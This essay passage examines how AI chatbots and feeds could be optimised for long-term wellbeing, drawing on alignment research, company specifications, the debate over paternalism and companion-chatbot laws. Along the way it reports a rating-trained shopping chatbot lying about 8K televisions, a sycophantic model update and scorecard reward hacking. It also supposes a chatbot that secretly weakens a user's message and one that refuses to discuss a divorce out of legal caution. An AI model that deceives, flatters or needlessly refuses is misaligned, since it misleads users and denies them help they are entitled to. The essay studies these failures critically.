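Several recent proposals would change what developers aim for as well as what they measure. *Positive Alignment*, written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls for systems that remain safe while actively supporting people's flourishing in ways that users and communities choose. It observes that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. It adds a fourth family of theories, perfectionism, to hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Perfectionism holds that a person flourishes by developing and using human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. The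 paper recommends drawing on all four families, and warns that training towards one proxy for wellbeing, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the wellbeing it is meant to serve.

They hope for a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people reach worthwhile goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. If the cycle always worked, one score might be enough, because the dimensions of flourishing would all rise together. But they accept that these dimensions "do not reliably align with one another", which is a good reason to measure them separately.

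One of their suggested measures, scaffolded success, would suit the self-direction row. A chatbot succeeds by this measure if it helps someone complete a task and learn to do it alone. For the brother, that might mean writing his third difficult message without help. The proposal is a research agenda, though, and includes no trial in which a model built this way left people better off.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, focus more on how information about values gets lost. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. They argue that preference rankings can't prevent this loss because a ranking doesn't include the reasons behind it. A person who puts career before family gets the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents'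 disapproval. Plain-text instructions are not enough either, since an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle what to do when a student wants the answers to a take-home exam.

Their alternative is "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value without saying which values are right. One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer, because asking for their preferences might only show that they disagree about what she should do, and asking for principles might produce slogans. Two people who disagree about abortion may both say they would look for kind and supportive words. The method counts such considerations as values only if people care about them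 for more than their consequences.

This could help with choosing the goods for a scorecard and discussing trade-offs. Edelman and colleagues describe how two conflicting values, such as honesty and tact, may both serve a wider one, such as respect for the person one is talking to. The wider value can then explain when each should give way. But somebody still has to judge whether a consideration is a value or only a means, and people may disagree, for example, about whether family honour is a value or a way of avoiding gossip. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

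Kazeev and Phan distrust preferences for a different reason. They think even coherent, widely shared preferences can damage societies, for instance where most people treat favouritism in hiring as normal. They propose an objective floor for AI systems, in which competence is the goal and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. A system should adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements, such as over how to weigh family duty against independence, but not to values that violate the floor, such as the view that bribery is fine.

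Their argument for a scorecard is most useful where it treats honesty as a limit instead of one score among several. A system trained on outcomes could learn that some lies improve them. Exaggerating a medicine's benefits may persuade a patient to keep taking it, and overstating a runner's chances may get her through training. If true belief is just another score, a large enough gain in mood or health could outweigh a loss there, and the scorecard would reward deceiving people for their own good. A firm rule against deception prevents this but still lets a chatbot choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor would.

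But this floor does not set a minimum for wellbeing, because it protects only one row of the scorecard and does not prevent losses in relationships or self-direction. A companion chatbot could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and still take up the evenings that a lonely man might have spent making friends. Kazeev and Phan also let the user's goal determine what counts as competence, so a man who asks for help winning a quarrel may get excellent help with the wrong goal.

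### Who picks the list?

Pluralists disagree about how many fundamental values there are and which ones belong on the list, as the philosopher Blum notes. A company that chose which values to assess by itself could present its own idea of a good life as a neutral measurement. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that engineering alone cannot settle such questions. One has to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. Success for one group does not guarantee success for another.

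Kazeev and Phan face the same objection, that their floor is a product of Western culture. They reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than people's preferences, as accuracy can be checked against the facts. This reply works fairly well for the true-belief row but less well for self-direction, because cultures differ over how far an adult should decide things without consulting the family, and no outside fact shows who is right.

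An assessor can at least check how much the result depends on which goods are listed. In the invented case, the four goods, weighted equally, total −4. Dropping mood changes the total to −7, dropping relationships to −1, and dropping either true belief or self-direction to −2. The total therefore stays negative if a critic rejects any one good, but it rises to +1 if the critic rejects both relationships and self-direction. The check can't reveal a good that nobody thought to list, so people outside the company need to be able to add one.

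A company that measures only approval has also chosen what to count, so leaving the goods off the scorecard would not avoid the problem.

### Would the scorecard become another proxy?

The gap would reappear if the company trained its chatbot to raise the assessment's scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted goods applies to a proxy with four items as much as to a proxy with one. A chatbot rewarded for users' social contact might urge everyone to text a friend every evening, which would raise the count of contacts while the friends grew tired of the messages. Kazeev and Phan answer that an outcome, unlike a rater, can't be flattered. That is true of an outcome like a business's survival, but people's reports about their friendships are easier to influence.

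Using the scorecard only to choose between finished versions reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that are all equally good for people. By chance alone, the highest-scoring version will on average score about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, it will probably overstate how good the version is. Testing the version again on new users gives an unbiased estimate.

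Several scores are also harder to fake than one. The trick with the text messages would raise the amount of contact but not the friends' own reports, and the mismatch would be a warning. This works only if the measures come from different people and sources. If every score depended on what the user told the chatbot, a more persuasive chatbot could raise them all.

### Could a monist use the same scorecard?

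Monists can use this assessment too, and many should. A hedonist who thinks that only pleasure matters still has to predict it, and people's friendships, skills and grasp of the facts are likely to affect how they feel in later years. She can read the −3 for relationships as a forecast of unhappiness that the mood survey hasn't yet picked up. The separate rows help her because she can't measure a lifetime of pleasure directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes foundational from non-foundational pluralism, and a monist can be a non-foundational pluralist, who uses many values in everyday decisions but holds that only one is fundamental.

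The scorecard therefore can't prove that value pluralism is true, and people can use it without believing that it is. Monists and pluralists disagree about what would settle a case. If the company followed its users for ten years and found that those with fewer friends felt just as good throughout, a hedonist would remove the −3 as a failed forecast, but most welfare pluralists would keep it.

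## What could be optimised instead, and who should decide?

A scorecard can help a company choose between two finished versions of a chatbot every few months, but training needs a much more frequent signal. Researchers and companies have proposed several replacements for clicks and thumbs-up ratings. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success for each one, and it isn't obvious that a company should decide this for its users.

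### Asking people what they want to see

A platform can survey a few users about a few posts, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add the prediction to its ranking formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform said its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

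*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, to use survey answers in recommending videos. The app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" during about 0.5% of views. Users respond to fewer than 2% of those requests, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. The engineers gave these answers their own part of the ranking model so that the much larger volume of data on behaviour would not outweigh them.

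In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about 0.5%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting value to users, but a week is too short to show that, and the app asks its question while the video is still playing. They had also checked that people engaged more with videos they called satisfying. A question that exposed a conflict between satisfaction and engagement would have done badly on that check.

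Better questions may bring out something closer to a reflective preference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for and which kinds of post would spoil it, while the others revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. Those who worked alone split almost evenly. The interviews helped people say what they wanted, but participants judged samples of posts rather than using the feeds for a month.

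Even a feed based on a perfect record of what people want to see would have the same limits as the simulated Twitter feed, which removed attacks on the reader's own side but kept attacks on the other side.

### Rewarding return visits

People may scroll on impulse tonight but are less likely to keep coming back for months to something useless. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to separate the impulsive part of a user from the reflective part. In their model, each visit makes further visits more likely for a while. The rate at which a user arrives at time t is

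λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where μ is a background rate and the sum runs over her past visits, each at a time t′. A visit triggers α₁ further visits on average through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The β terms say how quickly each effect fades, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster.

Suppose β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. Then 86% of the visits triggered by impulse come within a day, and almost none come after a week. About half of the visits triggered by usefulness come after more than a week. An algorithm can therefore learn which content is useful from how long its effect on visits lasts. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works under mild conditions if people behave as the model assumes.

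The paper tests the method only on synthetic data and does not model long-term addiction. In the UK trial, people's sadness at parting from a chatbot grew over four weeks. If an attachment like that brought people back for months, the model would count their return as usefulness.

Companies that optimise over longer periods mostly still measure use. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month experiment at Pinterest, with around 12 million users in each group, that raised measures of revisit clicks by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that uses early feedback to predict how much activity a show will bring over 60 days. In an A/B test, it shifted recommendations towards shows that people stuck with. The same technique could help with wellbeing if researchers found early signs that predicted it.

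Such signs are hard to find even for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined people who rarely used a platform, about 4% of whom went on to use it regularly. Several shallow signals seemed to predict this change, but the association reversed after the researchers controlled for how much content people had seen.

Optimising engagement over a longer period can still improve what people see. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube's watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but more than recovered within three months. Some low-quality content therefore drives users away eventually,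 which gives a company with a long-term view a commercial reason to remove it, but no such reason to remove content that harms people who stay.

### Judging advice after the consequences

A rater who judges advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the judgement later. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers use simulated ones. A chatbot gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and another language model simulates the outcome. The rater sees that outcome before rating the conversation.

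The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't get a better simulated outcome by making a product sound better than it is.

The researchers tested this in an imaginary shop where only the chatbot could see the full details of three products. A simulated customer might want a television with 8K resolution. Her utility was −1 if she bought one without it, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price she paid. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

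They then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots trained in each way. Participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and decided whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
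| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings. On average, people who used the one trained on those ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing. Within this game that is a harm, not just a missed benefit, though participants followed assigned requirements and didn't receive a real television.

Hindsight works well here because anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution. But nobody can check how the sister would have answered a kinder message from her brother. A simulator that predicted every family quarrel would end in reconciliation would train a chatbot to recommend apologies to everyone, including people whose relatives mistreat them. Hindsight also fails when the advice changes the person who judges it. For example, after a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he approves of the change.

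### Rewarding less regret and more progress

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems on delayed outcomes such as lower regret, greater clarity and progress towards a user's goals. They describe three methods, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting someone to consider another person's perspective. The second is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to follow up with people and compare whole conversations by their results.

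A predictive model can turn one distant outcome into a score for every reply. Let Φ be the predicted probability of a good outcome. In its simplest form, each reply earns

extra reward = Φ(after the reply) − Φ(before the reply)

Suppose the model estimates a 40% chance that the brother will be on good terms with his sister in six weeks. The question about her week raises this to 55%, and an angry draft lowers it to 50%. The two replies score +0.15 and −0.05. Their sum, +0.10, depends only on the first and last estimates, so the chatbot can't gain by prolonging the conversation. As Anderson and colleagues stress, this method helps work out which replies deserve credit, but somebody still has to decide what a good outcome is.

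Reducing regret is a risky target because a chatbot could do it either by giving better advice or by persuading people that a break with their family was overdue. Progress towards goals is easier to check, but a chatbot rewarded for it might encourage people to set easy goals.

A company can also expect only limited gains from changing a feed's ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Narrower aims have worked better. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise their general wellbeing. A company might do more good by picking one specific harm and asking users whether it has become less common.

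### What do OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for?

A written specification can also tell a model to serve users' long-term interests. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Such a person gives us a reason to come back without making us feel compelled to. The constitution accepts reliance that someone would endorse on reflection. For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. The constitution also warns Claude against being paternalistic.

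In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), its clearest statement on the subject, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also considers whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it says shows that ChatGPT is useful. For a question such as whether to leave a partner, it wants ChatGPT to help the user think and not simply give an answer. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its specification that tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In January 2026, when it announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it does not optimise for time spent there.

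Both companies reject engagement as the goal, at least in writing. But OpenAI treats return visits as evidence of usefulness, and that inference fails when people return to a product out of attachment. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 also showed that a written aim doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Neither company commits in these documents to publishing how its users' lives change.

### A mode that people choose

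Anderson and colleagues don't want to replace the ordinary chatbot, which they consider suitable for coding or summarising. They propose that every provider offer at least one easily available mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. The user would choose among three roles:

- A concierge does what the user asks. It would write the brother's message.
- A collaborator thinks with him. It might ask what he wants to happen after his sister reads the message.
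- A coach challenges him when it matters. It might point out that he has described only his own week, and suggest that he ring her first.

A coach would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change modes. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and point them out before suggesting outside help. Providers would disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the same tests after major updates.

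Anderson and colleagues propose this mode but report no trial of it. They argue that a new interface would not be enough, because a model trained for approval would keep drifting back towards seeking it. A fair test would compare the coach with a chatbot only instructed to act as one, and include a group with no chatbot.

The coach mode may attract few users. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users used any ranking controls other than following accounts. The people who choose the coach mode may also be those who already handle advice well. If so, their good results would not show that the mode helps, and the people most at risk from flattery would still be using the default.

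### The case against optimising for wellbeing

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." One of his reasons was that even the most ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can.

A developer knows even less about the people it advises than Mill's interfering neighbour does, because it never meets them. A trial might show that most people do better when a chatbot challenges them, but the next user may be a woman who has spent years doubting herself and needs someone to agree with her. If the chatbot is wrong about her, it may be wrong in the same way about thousands of others. Mill valued "experiments in living", in which people try different ways of life and learn from the results.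 If one company promotes its idea of a good life in millions of conversations a day, there could be fewer such experiments to learn from.

Knowing better than users what is good for them would not give a developer the authority to impose it. A cardiologist may know exactly what butter is doing to her neighbour, but she has no right to go into his kitchen and throw it away. Agreeing to use a chatbot for help with one's own purposes does not authorise its developer to try to improve the user.

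The economist Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe that each of us has an inner rational self with consistent preferences. He therefore objects to the way many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. He proposes judging institutions by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they may come to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. If a man watches comedy on Monday and wishes on Tuesday that he had read history, an institution serves him by offering both.

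This challenges the model of the woman with the video app. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that she could be seen as having two conflicting sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective set as the real one. Sugden would ask why those preferences should take priority over her wish to enjoy the videos.

Companies can also use "wellbeing" to disguise other motives. Participants at the workshop discussed how a platform can try out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and presented this as good for people's wellbeing. When it surveyed 100,000 people, it found no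 difference in general wellbeing between users with the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. A chatbot company that fears lawsuits could similarly claim to be protecting users when its model refuses to discuss a divorce.

### How far do the replies go?

Mill objected to compulsion, but he thought others may reason with, plead with and try to persuade someone who is about to ruin himself. A coach that openly disagrees with the brother and then writes his message if he insists stays within Mill's limits, while a chatbot that secretly writes a weaker message does not. Mill also excluded children from his principle, so it doesn't rule out protecting them.

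A company has to pick some default, and any default steers people. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the option on, 0.72% hid the counts, but 35% left them hidden when they had to turn it off, so the default made the difference for about a third of people. Training on thumbs-up ratings isn't neutral either, but that doesn't give a company the right to choose whatever it thinks is good for people. Anderson and colleagues accept that labels and defaults can steer people towards a mode even when it is optional, and they want outsiders to audit these choices.

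People can also authorise restrictions on themselves. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens. In the experiment on digital addiction, many people chose limits on their own screen time and then used their phones less. *Positive Alignment* calls guidance that users have authorised "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition". But such a restriction won't stop someone at midnight if she can leave the coach with one tap, and never letting her leave would resemble the control that Mill feared. A reasonable compromise is to make leaving take effect the next morning, so that she can change her mind but can't act on impulse.

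Sugden's criterion counts a restriction as a lost opportunity even when people choose it for themselves. His view is least convincing here, because people also want to be able to make plans that will still bind them tomorrow.

Finally, a company can respect people's choices without working to weaken their self-control. A host who locks the potato chips away from an adult guest is overbearing, but one who leaves the bowl empty until someone asks is not. A host who keeps adjusting the recipe until nobody can stop eating goes beyond respecting his guests' choices and weakens their self-control. Similarly, a feed can drop autoplay and still play any video on request. This reply supports removing pressure that a company added itself, but it gives much less support to a chatbot that tries to make its users wiser.

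### When OpenAI removed GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the older and warmer model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman said paying users would get the old model back, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer.

An opponent of paternalism can point out that these adults knew what they valued and OpenAI did not. Some had built their writing habits around GPT-4o, and others found its company comforting. OpenAI removed the model without warning and misjudged how much it mattered to them. On Sugden's view, losing the option made them worse off, whether or not they could prove it was good for them. A hedonist would count their distress as a harm, however the model had affected them before.

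A defender of wellbeing can reply that people also protest when they lose something that harms them. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April. If people would have mourned the model whether it helped or harmed them, their grief is no evidence either way. Altman wrote on 10 August that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it nudged them away from their longer-term wellbeing, however they defined it.

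The episode can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI was mainly simplifying its product, not trying to wean people off a companion, and the users who complained were not a random sample. The company could have learned much more by first removing the model for randomly chosen users and asking everyone how they were a month later.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is still a very large number of people, and the figure understates demand because users had to pay for access and pick an older model over the default.

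Both sides have reason to want a slower withdrawal. Advance notice, a period of overlap and a way to export old conversations would have respected people's choices and reduced the shock. Users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, which suggests to Anderson and colleagues that one personality can't suit every purpose.

### What does the law require?

Laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with crises and disclosure. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets people sue if a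 violation injures them.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed this provision before the bill passed.

Rules on addictive design target a product's features more than its effects. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and defines such a feed by its use of personal data to choose posts. A platform can therefore comply without measuring whether anyone is addicted, and evidence that its users are thriving doesn't exempt it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely declined to block the law, but blocked a rule about displaying likes.

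The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing wellbeing. It requires very large platforms to assess risks that include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act through features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. It said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok disputed this. The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit certain vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

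American courts have begun to treat harmful design as a possible product defect. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's lawsuit to proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company whose product she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Such cases give companies a financial reason to look for harm, but also a reason not to record it, since internal research can become evidence against them.

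In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed the most direct monitoring. Its draft rules would require providers of humanlike chatbots to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. This would detect distress, but it would also give companies and the state a record of people's private feelings, which is a strong reason to prefer voluntary surveys.

None of these American or European rules requires a company to measure how its users' wellbeing changes over time, or to compare them with people who use a different version of the product or don't use it at all. A company can comply with the companion laws by posting its procedures, counting its referrals and reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine.
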